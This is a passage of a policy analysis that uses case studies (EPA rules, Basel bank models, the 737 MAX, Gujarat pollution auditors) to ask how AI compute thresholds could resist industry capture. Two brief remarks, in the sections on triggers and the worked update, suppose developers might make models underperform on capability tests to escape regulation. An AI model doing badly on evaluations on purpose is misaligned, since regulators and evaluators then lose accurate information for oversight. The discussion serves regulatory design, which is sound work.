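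Court rulings are better evidence that some rules were too lenient. Opponents fought six of the 90 rules to a judgment, and environmental groups successfully challenged five of them. But those six are not a fair sample of the 90, because opponents chose which rules were worth suing over. Judicial review also depends on earlier participation, since a group that did not comment on a rule generally cannot challenge it in court.

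Public-interest groups sent an average of 9.7 comments on each of the twelve rules that major newspapers covered and 1.4 on each of the others. They may have unintentionally made the imbalance worse, because the EPA issued 73% of the rules under court deadlines that environmental groups had probably sued to obtain. An agency in a hurry has less time to find its own information and so may depend more on the companies.

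Wagner and colleagues suggested requiring agencies to record their informal contacts with outside groups, which would take little effort. But the EPA was already recording many of these contacts voluntarily, which is how the researchers could count them, and the imbalance persisted. A public log helps outsiders notice when only one side is talking to the regulator, but it doesn't provide anyone to speak for the other side.

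### Banks' own risk models

Bank regulators need to know how likely a bank's borrowers are to default, because they want banks to hold more capital against riskier loans. Unlike a bank's size, this likelihood does not appear in its accounts. Under Basel I, the international agreement of 1988, the capital requirement was the same for nearly all business loans, so a bank could earn more by lending to riskier companies without holding more capital. Basel II, which Germany adopted in 2007, let banks estimate each borrower's probability of default with their own models, and a lower estimate reduced the capital a bank had to hold.

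A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years before a supervisor would approve it. The bank then had to validate the model every year. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, too many for a supervisor to check thoroughly.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested the estimates in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. German supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years, so a company might have loans from two large banks, one of which already used its estimate to set its capital while the other was still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the chance that this company would default within a year, so their answers should have been similar.

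For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower than those that did not. This cut the required capital for a typical borrower by 12.5–17.5%. Yet the loans with the lower estimates had similar or higher losses. The banks also charged similar or higher interest on them, which suggests they knew these loans were no safer.

Behn and colleagues also calculated that required capital would rise by €34.7 billion, or 76%, if regulators replaced the banks' estimates with the default rates that actually followed. This figure is rougher than the comparison between banks, because the study period included a recession, when defaults can exceed even a sound estimate. But the underestimation appeared in every year of the study, including the recovery. An earlier version of the paper put the average gap between estimated and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage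 points.

Banks that were short of capital and banks whose business was mostly lending had the most to gain from low estimates, and they tended to report lower ones. The problem was worse under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

None of this required fraud. When a supervisor approved a portfolio, the bank's estimates for its existing borrowers did not change significantly. But by 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated the default rate by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compared this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, a loan officer who doubts a borrower's management may leave those doubts out of the rating when a better rating saves the bank money.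 An honest estimate of the compute multiplier could become less reliable in the same way once a legal threshold depended on it.

The reform also favoured large banks. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study adopted the new approach, because building the models and getting them approved was expensive. Those banks then increased their lending by about 9% relative to the rest.

### The output floor

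In December 2017, the Basel Committee, which writes the international agreements, limited how much a bank can gain from its own models. Its rule, called the output floor, applies to risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. A bank calculates this total once with its own models (M) and once with standard weights that regulators set (S). It then has to use

risk-weighted assets = the larger of M and 0.725 × S.

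Suppose the standard weights give a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and it must hold capital worth 8% of the total it uses.

| Total from the bank's models | Total the bank must use | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| €90 billion | €90 billion | €7.2 billion |
| €75 billion | €75 billion | €6.0 billion |
| €60 billion | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |
| €40 billion | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |

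Once the models' total falls below €72.5 billion, the bank gains nothing from a lower estimate. The regulator does not have to find out whether the bank was honest in reporting a total of €40 billion, because that total has the same effect as €60 billion. This is the main reason a floor appeals to a regulator that cannot check a company's model.

However, the floor still allows smaller distortions. In the German study, the loans still awaiting approval had an average standard weight of 61.6%, while the banks' models would have given them 59%. If a bank understated its capital needs by 17.5%, the top of the range that Behn and colleagues found, its average weight would fall from 59% to about 49%. That is still above the floor of about 45% (72.5% of 61.6%), so the floor would not have affected this bank. This is only a rough check, because the Basel Committee changed the standard weights at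 the same time, but it suggests that the floor mainly restrains banks with unusually favourable models.

A floor also brings back some of the problem the models were supposed to solve. For a bank at the floor, a loan to a very safe company requires as much extra capital as a loan to a weaker company with the same standard risk weight. The bank again has a reason to prefer the riskier loan, which usually pays more interest.

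Banks can still lobby over the standard weights and the timetable. The European Union is phasing in the floor, starting at 50% in 2025 and reaching 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, it also lets banks calculate the floor using a standard weight of 65% instead of 100% for some companies without a credit rating. A company qualifies only if the bank estimates its probability of default at 0.5% or less, so the banks' own models still influence the floor that is supposed to limit their effect.

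### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. When it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

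Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS, flight-control software that then repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Much of the FAA did not know how powerful MCAS had become. Boeing originally designed it to move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA safety assessments describing this change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not.

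In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that Boeing staff had worried in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as part of an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, and the committee found no evidence that the company had told the FAA about the test.

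Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training requirements low. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of Boeing's representatives in the certification system who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

The House committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, which shows that a regulator can have the right facts and still fail to act on them.

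The official inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received fragmented information about MCAS and would probably have examined it more closely if its technical staff had known the details. But a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound in principle and recommended improving it. Both views fit the facts, since the FAA had delegated similar work for decades with a very good safety record.

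Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it and give them advisers at the agency they can contact directly. Manufacturers may not interfere with these employees' work, and must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. Before the FAA can delegate approval of a new safety-critical feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

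The law addresses most of what went wrong with MCAS, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works. An expert panel set up by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere. But the law had left the FAA's representatives on Boeing's payroll, and the panel found that managers could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and furloughs.

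A month before that report, a panel had blown out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight. The cause was a manufacturing error, not a hidden design feature, so the accident is weak evidence about the new certification rules. In 2019, the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025, it allowed Boeing to issue them again, but only in alternate weeks, with the FAA issuing them in the others. This gives the FAA a regular sample of aircraft it has inspected itself to compare with those Boeing approved.

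### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat supervises about 20,000 plants, far more than it can measure itself. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports the readings to the regulator.

The system's rules included many of the usual protections. The regulator certified auditors and reviewed them every two years. No auditor could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and one who filed a false report could lose the right to work. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor known for leniency could expect more business. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have been taking all the required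 measurements.

Duflo and colleagues ran their experiment with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from one of the trial's funders, the regulator took part from the start, and its staff were on the study team. The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, entered a reformed system, and the rest kept the usual one.

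| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Independent repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | 20% of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year |
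| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat measurements, or back-checks, testing for the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Late in the trial, the researchers also back-checked some plants in the usual system, which let them compare the honesty of the two groups.

Under the usual system in Gujarat, auditors made up many of their pollution readings. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but back-checks, which measured the pollution a second time, found that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checks. French firms similarly cluster just below 50 employees, but without a second measurement it was hard to tell how many had really stayed small.

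The reform made auditors much more truthful, though not completely. In the reformed group, 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from selecting better auditors.

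The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. The improvement came mainly from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall reduction was partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

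Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is because accurate information changed plants' behaviour only where they expected the regulator to act on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

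The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. Their other evidence suggests that at least two of them mattered. When the accuracy bonus started in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Auditors in the usual system also became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants. Duflo and colleagues thought the changes depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately. Back-checks also needed to be combined with random assignment, because auditors could otherwise still win customers by being lenient.

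They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and they warned that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. The reform also did nothing about plants that filed no report, about 30% of the reformed group in both years.

### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they work, not by how useful they would be if they worked.

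| Rank | Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random assignment and central payment of auditors, with back-checks and pay for accuracy | Randomised trial with 473 plants | Two industrial regions of one Indian state, only two years, and no separate test of each part |
| 2 | A floor under what a company's own model can achieve | The limit follows from arithmetic, and a strong study documents the problem | No comparable test of whether it makes banks safer |
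| 3 | Review by courts | Environmental groups successfully challenged five of six air-pollution rules | Few cases, and only for groups that took part earlier |
| 4 | Closer control of employees who act for the regulator | Official inquiries into the 737 MAX, and a panel's report on Boeing | Little evidence yet about safety |
| 5 | A public record of contacts with industry | A suggestion from Wagner and colleagues | The EPA kept partial records, and the imbalance persisted |

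The evidence for the first remedy is much stronger than the evidence for the second. The Gujarat trial measured changes in honesty and pollution against a comparison group. The output floor limits a bank's gain, but we do not know how banks will adjust their lending or lobbying in response. The order of the third and fourth remedies is debatable, because court victories and official inquiries are different kinds of evidence.

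Two common safeguards, advance approval and certification, work badly when a regulator relies on them alone. German supervisors approved the banks' models in advance, and the models' estimates were still too low. Gujarat certified its auditors and limited how long they could work for a plant, but the auditors still falsified their readings. Approval and certification show that a company or auditor can give an accurate answer, but that does little good if an inaccurate answer is more profitable.

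The Gujarat remedy is also harder to apply where the measurement is hard to repeat. A second team can visit a factory and take another water sample within days, but checking whether MCAS was safe required a simulator, the design documents and people who understood both. Duflo and colleagues suggested that auditors' assignments might have to last longer than a year in complicated fields, where an auditor may need a long time to learn how a company works.

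### The cost of keeping industry at a distance

A regulator that avoids industry loses knowledge it needs. In earlier research quoted by Wagner and colleagues, an EPA official said the agency asked companies for help early because otherwise "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". The EPA commissioned more than twenty outside studies per rule on average and still needed the companies' help. Without that help, it might have required equipment that did not work in a particular kind of factory, or missed a cheaper way to achieve the same reduction in pollution.

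Replacing industry's experts with public ones would be expensive. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told Congress that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The agency would also have had to recruit many of them from the manufacturers, or train them for years on aircraft the manufacturers already understood.

Ignoring companies' estimates also has a drawback. Under Basel I's flat charges, regulators did not have to rely on what banks said about borrowers, but the rules treated safe and risky companies alike. The German banks did know useful things about their borrowers, and much of that knowledge went into the interest rates they charged. Those rates predicted defaults better than the estimates the banks gave to supervisors. A bank loses money if it sets an interest rate too low, whereas a low estimate of risk reduces the capital it must hold. Regulators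 can therefore learn more from figures that a company uses to run its business than from figures it prepares for them.

Under the Gujarat reform, auditors still visited the plants, took samples and discussed pollution control with the people who ran the equipment. The plants lost only the power to choose their auditors and set the auditors' pay.

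## Which safeguards would make an AI threshold harder to capture?

A compute threshold would be hardest to capture if it changed on a schedule, without anyone having to lobby for the change, and if the figures behind it came from compulsory reports that outsiders checked. No AI law works this way yet. California has the most open procedure for reviewing a threshold, and the European Union has the strongest powers to demand information from developers.

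### Who decides, and how often

SB 53 leaves California's threshold to the legislature but requires a yearly review. Under section 22757.14, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to take five things into account:

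1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal law.
2. Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether a developer can tell, before training or deploying a model, that the law will cover it.
4. How simple it is to work out who is covered.
5. Whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer.

The preference for simple definitions that outsiders can verify protects against capture. For example, it weighs against using effective compute, which only the developer could calculate. But the instruction to align with federal law could make capture easier, since a company that obtained a lenient definition from Congress would have an advantage in seeking the same one from California.

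None of the five criteria covers how dangerous the models near the threshold are. The Department's task is to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The largest training runs grow every year, so a company could cite those words to argue for a higher threshold. A finding in the law, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, but leaves them to future legislation.

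The California Department of Technology collected comments through an online form until 1 June 2026. It said that it would review only comments submitted through the form, that it might publish every response with the sender's name, and that nobody should include confidential or proprietary information. These rules make it harder for a company to sway the recommendation with a briefing that its rivals never see. Publishing the named responses would also let anyone compare what a company told the Department with what it told Congress.

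However, the bar on confidential material excludes the training totals and efficiency experiment results that the Department needs to estimate a multiplier, because companies keep both secret. A company can use the form to argue for a number without supplying the data behind it. The form also closed before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July and Anthropic described its training totals in December. The Department may consider later evidence, but the public could not use the form to comment on it.

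The first report is due on 1 January 2027, with another every January after that. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the State of California's official list of these reports, showed none filed by August 2026. AB 1, introduced on 7 December, before the first report was due, would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, according to Mowshowitz. The session starts in earnest on 4 January (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), so the Department's advice may arrive just in time. The legislature does not have to follow that advice or explain why it disagrees.

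California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold in statute, which protects it from quiet lobbying of an agency because any change needs a public vote. But a company that likes the current threshold can keep it by preventing a vote. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, and LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) both stressed that the definition has to keep changing.

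An agency can update a threshold more easily than a legislature can. SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it in 2024, would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the changes. The European Commission has a similar power to change the EU's threshold through delegated acts. Companies will lobby an agency that can change the number, and they can also compete for seats on a board. The Center for Data Innovation wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a regularly updated definition, based on capabilities, "in consultation with the private sector". It names nobody else to consult, which risks the imbalance that Wagner and colleagues found at the Environmental Protection Agency.

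Setting the threshold by formula, as the United States does with its indexed merger threshold, removes the yearly decision. No AI law adjusts its compute threshold this way, and a formula based on the compute multiplier would only shift the lobbying to whoever estimates the multiplier. A legislature could instead write a schedule into the statute, such as halving the threshold every January unless the agency publishes reasons to do otherwise.

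The main advantage of a schedule is that a company can no longer keep the old threshold through delay. It would have to persuade the agency to make an exception, which the agency would have to defend in public. Delay would instead help a company that wants the threshold to fall, but the threshold would fall by at most a factor of two a year.

### Where the facts come from

A legislature still has to check its schedule against what developers can do, and developers hold most of the evidence. The simplest remedy is to make them report it confidentially. Every developer with a model above, say, a tenth of the threshold would file its total training compute with the agency, broken down into pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and teacher models. A senior officer would sign the report, and a false figure would bring a fine. Because reporting would start below the threshold, the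 agency would know about near-frontier developers before the main duties applied to them.

Compulsory reports make it harder for a company to mislead by choosing what to mention, but it could still move work to an affiliate or into a category the form doesn't cover. Keeping the reports secret also prevents critics from checking the agency's conclusions, although the agency could publish industry-wide figures, such as the number of models in each range. SB 53 already takes a similar approach to whistleblower reports, requiring the Attorney General to give the legislature "anonymized and aggregated" information about them each year.

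The EU comes closest to having this safeguard. A developer must notify the Commission that a model has passed the threshold and keep technical documentation that includes the compute used in training. The AI Office can ask for that documentation, and a developer that gives a misleading answer can be fined. SB 53 requires public reports, but they do not have to include the total compute used in training.

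California's SB 27 would make the largest developers publish how they divide their computing between research and other uses. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) pointed out that independent checks of those reports would start only in October 2028, eighteen months after the bill's limits on research computing take effect. They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

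Regulators could set a **fixed accounting rule**, since reports are comparable only if every developer counts in the same way. The rule would settle whether a combined multiplication and addition is one operation or two, how to treat different number formats, and which earlier models to include. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let a developer choose its own method if it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used slightly more than 10^25. SB 27 would also let developers choose. Lifland and colleagues expect them to pick whichever method and assignment of chips to tasks makes their research share look smallest.

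The most difficult choice is how to count training done by another company. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which relies heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, SB 53 would seem to count Alibaba's pre-training as well as Airbnb's own training. Alibaba had not disclosed its total, so neither Airbnb nor the state could tell whether the sum exceeded 10^26. But if the law did not count the base model's training, a company could build a near-frontier product on it and have no duties.

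Curl suggested counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. The Department of Technology could recommend this, but only the legislature could adopt it. Companies would then argue about what "substantial" means, but that seems a smaller problem than unintentionally covering Airbnb.

Curl also thought that a distilled model's compute total might have to include the compute used to train its teacher. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that coverage, as the Center for Data Innovation noted. Regulators could compromise by counting the teacher's compute only if the developer or an affiliate trained it, because the developer would then know the figure. Some developers would probably respond by distilling from unaffiliated developers' models instead.

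**Audits.** An auditor can compare a developer's declared total with records of chips and running time. Suppose a developer declares 3 × 10^25 operations for a 90-day run on 20,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and averaged 40% of that speed, the run used about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. The developer may have a good explanation, such as idle chips or other experiments, but it would have to provide evidence. Cloud companies' bills would make under-reporting harder, though less so where the cloud company owns part of the developer.

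California Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditors in September 2026. According to his November announcement, SB 813 establishes a framework for organisations that independently verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that conflicts of interest remained a concern and that more than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter calling for standards. The certified pollution auditors in Gujarat showed that registration alone is weak protection.

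AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators to work inside large developers, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). These evaluators would have less reason to please the company to win more work, but may still hope for a job there. The bill's summary concerns oversight of catastrophic risk, so legislators would need to ensure that the evaluators could also check training compute totals.

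**Independent multipliers.** Regulators can't tell from verified compute totals alone how quickly methods are improving. To measure this, a university or public institute could give models from different years the same tests and compare their reported totals, or train models itself. An experiment with 10^24 operations would cost about $1 million at $1 per 10^18 operations, the price at which SB 1047's two tests coincided. It would use a hundredth of the compute set by the American threshold, but 100,000 times as much as the biggest experiments by Patel and Han.

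Companies could influence such research by offering money, free computing or access to data on favourable terms. The institute should therefore disclose who paid and publish its method before it sees any results. No AI law yet requires an independent estimate of the multiplier.

The EU's scientific panel could provide one safeguard. Under the AI Act, the Commission selects up to 60 members for their expertise, and they must be independent of AI developers and declare their interests publicly. They advise the AI Office on how to classify models and help it develop evaluation methods. If they suspect that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations qualifies as a systemic risk, they can send the AI Office a formal alert. They can also ask the Commission to demand information from the developer.

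These powers give the EU, unlike the American states, a source of technical advice besides company briefings. But the Commission decides whether to demand the information, designate the model or change the threshold, so companies can concentrate their lobbying on the Commission. The independence rule also excludes the people who know most about current training methods, because they work for the developers. Some academic members may rely on companies for research money, and public declarations would reveal this but not prevent it.

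Regulators have to rely on companies to some extent, as Ziosi and colleagues accept in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of SB 53. They describe a dilemma in which regulating early may entrench bad policy but waiting may leave the public exposed. They defend an approach called "trust but verify", from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check what the companies say. For a threshold, this would mean that developers calculate their own compute totals and the state checks them against chip records. So far, California has trusted developers' calculations without setting up any routine check. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI.

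### What triggers the duties

Some conditions for bringing a company under the law are easier for companies to influence than others. The table compares five possible conditions on three of California's criteria and lists the companies with the most reason to lobby over each.

| Condition | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? | Most likely to lobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, roughly | Yes, with one accounting rule | Partly, from chip records | Near-frontier developers |
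| Capability tests | No | No | Yes, with access to the model | Developers with efficient methods, and evaluators |
| Revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes | Yes, if someone audits the accounts | Venture investors and start-ups |
| Research spending | Mostly | Depends on what counts as AI research | Partly | Laboratories with much capital and few sales |
| Share of the largest training run | Only once rivals have reported | No | Only by an agency with everyone's totals | The leader's closest rivals |

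Under Heim and Koessler's proposal, compute determines which developers must test their models, and the results determine what else they must do. Setting the threshold slightly too low would then do less harm, because a harmless model would need testing but not much more. SB 53 has a weak version of this. A large developer must define and assess its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Because the developer sets these thresholds itself, it doesn't need to lobby anyone to move them. If the state chose the tests instead, companies would lobby over them, and a developer might train a model to do badly on them.

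SB 53 also combines a test of the model with a test of the company (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's new bills would base the company test on research spending instead of revenue. AB 1 would put the heavier duties on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. SB 27's limits on research computing would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion in the past 12 months and trained a model using more than 10^25 operations.

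| Company | Yearly revenue | Yearly frontier AI research spending | Largest model (FLOP) | SB 53 now | AB 1 | SB 27's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $20 million | $300 million | 5 × 10^25 | No duties | Full duties | Do not apply |
| Well-funded laboratory | $50 million | $1.5 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Light duties | Full duties | Apply |
| Industrial group | $80 billion | $60 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | Full duties | Light duties | Do not apply |

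A spending test would cover a laboratory with few customers and exempt an industrial group that is only experimenting with AI. Venture investors have good reason to oppose it, because it would cover start-ups soon after they raised enough money to train a large model. Mowshowitz expected critics to call both SB 27 and AB 1 capture by the leading laboratories, and answered that only those laboratories would face meaningful restrictions. That answer is convincing for SB 27's $1 billion test but less so for AB 1, because $100 million a year is a modest budget for a company that trains large models.

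Companies can also influence a spending test by deciding what to call frontier research. SB 27 would count only spending on models above 10^25 operations, so a developer could reduce its counted spending by doing more of its research with smaller models. Lifland and colleagues think a newly trained model below that size can probably already outperform older, larger ones. A developer could also let start-ups do research with its models and then benefit from the results.

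Part of this gap would close if the law applied to all of a covered company's models, as the July 2025 version of SB 53 did. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six measures of a company's size: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, $500 million in yearly AI research spending, $500 million in yearly AI revenue, a training run above 10^26 operations, and more than 500 AI staff. A commission could adjust the compute figure.

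A company would find it hard to stay below all six. But the more conditions a law has, the more definitions companies can lobby over, and a company's valuation can change with the stock market even if its models haven't. Company-based rules also miss small firms with dangerous models, so they work better alongside a compute threshold than in place of one.

A threshold relative to the largest run would update automatically, but nobody could calculate it without compulsory reporting. It would also give the leading developer some control over the threshold. Suppose the five largest runs used 2 × 10^27, 10^27, 8 × 10^26, 5 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations, and the threshold is a tenth of the largest, or 2 × 10^26. If the leader doubled its run, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26 and the smallest of the five would no longer be covered. A threshold set at a tenth of the median run would stay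 at 8 × 10^25. No AI law uses either version, and neither would keep covering models of a given capability.

### Rules for officials and lobbyists

Rules on conduct make influence easier to see, though they cannot make an estimate correct. A contact log would record every meeting about the threshold and what each side argued. In most rulemaking at the US Federal Communications Commission, anyone who presents a case to officials in person must file a written summary, normally within two business days. California's form makes written comments to the Department visible but does not cover meetings with legislators, who make the decision. Companies can also speak through trade associations and think tanks, so a useful log would name whoever paid for the work.

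The way an agency is funded can also expose it to capture. New York and Illinois will make large developers help pay for their own supervision, which spares taxpayers and could pay for engineers. But the agency may start to treat the companies as customers. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, negotiates with drug companies every five years over their fees and the accompanying performance goals. A fee fixed by statute would avoid such negotiations, although companies could still ask legislators to cut it.

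Few people understand frontier training, and they move between government, research and industry. Of the 18 people in the Carnegie study's lead, writing and advisory roles, one has since gone to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California Office of Emergency Services, which helps administer SB 53. Nothing suggests that any of them shaped the study to suit a future employer. But officials who hope to work for a developer soon have a reason to avoid decisions it would dislike.

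California already bars many former state officials from being paid to lobby their old agency for a year after they leave. They can still join a developer and advise it in private. A longer or broader ban would prevent more of this but would discourage engineers from joining an agency, since companies pay far better. A narrower rule could bar anyone working on the yearly estimate from owning shares in a developer or discussing a job with one during the review. That would deter fewer recruits.

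Contact logs and job rules don't help unrepresented groups take part. In California, the Public Utilities Commission makes utilities cover the costs of consumer groups that contribute substantially to its decisions. A similar fund for AI could pay one technical expert to represent the public and another to represent small developers, with both given access to the confidential reports. A company might set up a friendly group to claim the money, so applicants should have to disclose their donors. No AI law has such a fund, but one would address the kind of imbalance found at the Environmental Protection Agency more directly than a contact log could.

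### A worked update

Suppose an agency has to update a threshold of 10^26 operations so that it keeps covering the same capability. The law lets it divide the threshold by any number from 2 to 3 each year. Three companies submit yearly multipliers of 2, 4 and 10. The agency publishes the three claims and asks each company exactly what it measured, rather than using their geometric mean of 4.3.

Company A, whose largest model used 6 × 10^25 operations, wants the threshold to stay where it is. Its multiplier of 2 compares the compute needed to predict text equally well after pre-training, so it leaves out reinforcement learning. Company B's multiplier of 4 leaves out the synthetic data it generated this year. Company C is far above the threshold and wants its rivals covered. Its multiplier of 10 leaves out a teacher model it trained this year.

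The agency then applies one accounting rule. Each company must confidentially report the smallest compute total with which it passed a fixed set of capability tests, giving one figure for last year and one for this year.

| Company | Its claim | Total last year (FLOP) | Total this year (FLOP) | Recalculated multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 |
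| C | 10 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4 |

The three recalculated multipliers still differ because each compares a company with its own past. Company A improved fivefold partly by catching up with Company B. The agency wants to know how little compute anyone needs to reach this capability, so it divides last year's lowest total, B's 4 × 10^25, by this year's lowest, A's 1.2 × 10^25, and gets about 3.3.

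Only two totals determine that result, so auditors chosen by the agency check those two first. A would gain by overstating this year's total, because that would make the multiplier look smaller. But if A declared more than 1.6 × 10^25, B's total would become the lowest, so A could not push the estimate below 2.5 on its own. The auditors also repeat some of the capability tests, in case a company has made an efficient model do badly to hide its efficiency.

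Next, the agency compares its answer with a university's independent estimate that the multiplier is between 2 and 8. If the answer had fallen outside that range, the agency would have had to explain it publicly and recheck the data. The multiplier may be different for larger models, so the agency will add harder tests next year.

Dividing by a multiplier of 3.3 would lower the threshold to 3 × 10^25 operations. The law allows division by at most 3, so the new threshold is 3.3 × 10^25, and it applies to models whose training starts at least a year later. The agency publishes both figures. If A then trains another model with 6 × 10^25 operations, it will have to test that model, and whether the heavier duties apply will depend on the results.

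### Does flexibility invite lobbying?

Updating a threshold keeps it from becoming obsolete but gives companies something to lobby over every year. The limits in the worked update are meant to reduce what a company can win. If the agency could choose any multiplier, accepting A's claim of 2 would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25, and accepting C's claim of 10 would put it at 10^25, a fivefold difference. With the limits, the threshold must be between 3.3 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, so lobbying could change it by a factor of at most 1.5 that year.

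Suppose the multiplier stays at 3.3 for three years. A fixed threshold would then be 37 times too high to cover the original capability. If companies persuaded the agency to divide the threshold by only 2 each year, it would be 4.6 times too high. In this case, even an agency that gave in to lobbying would keep the threshold much closer to the right level than a fixed number would.

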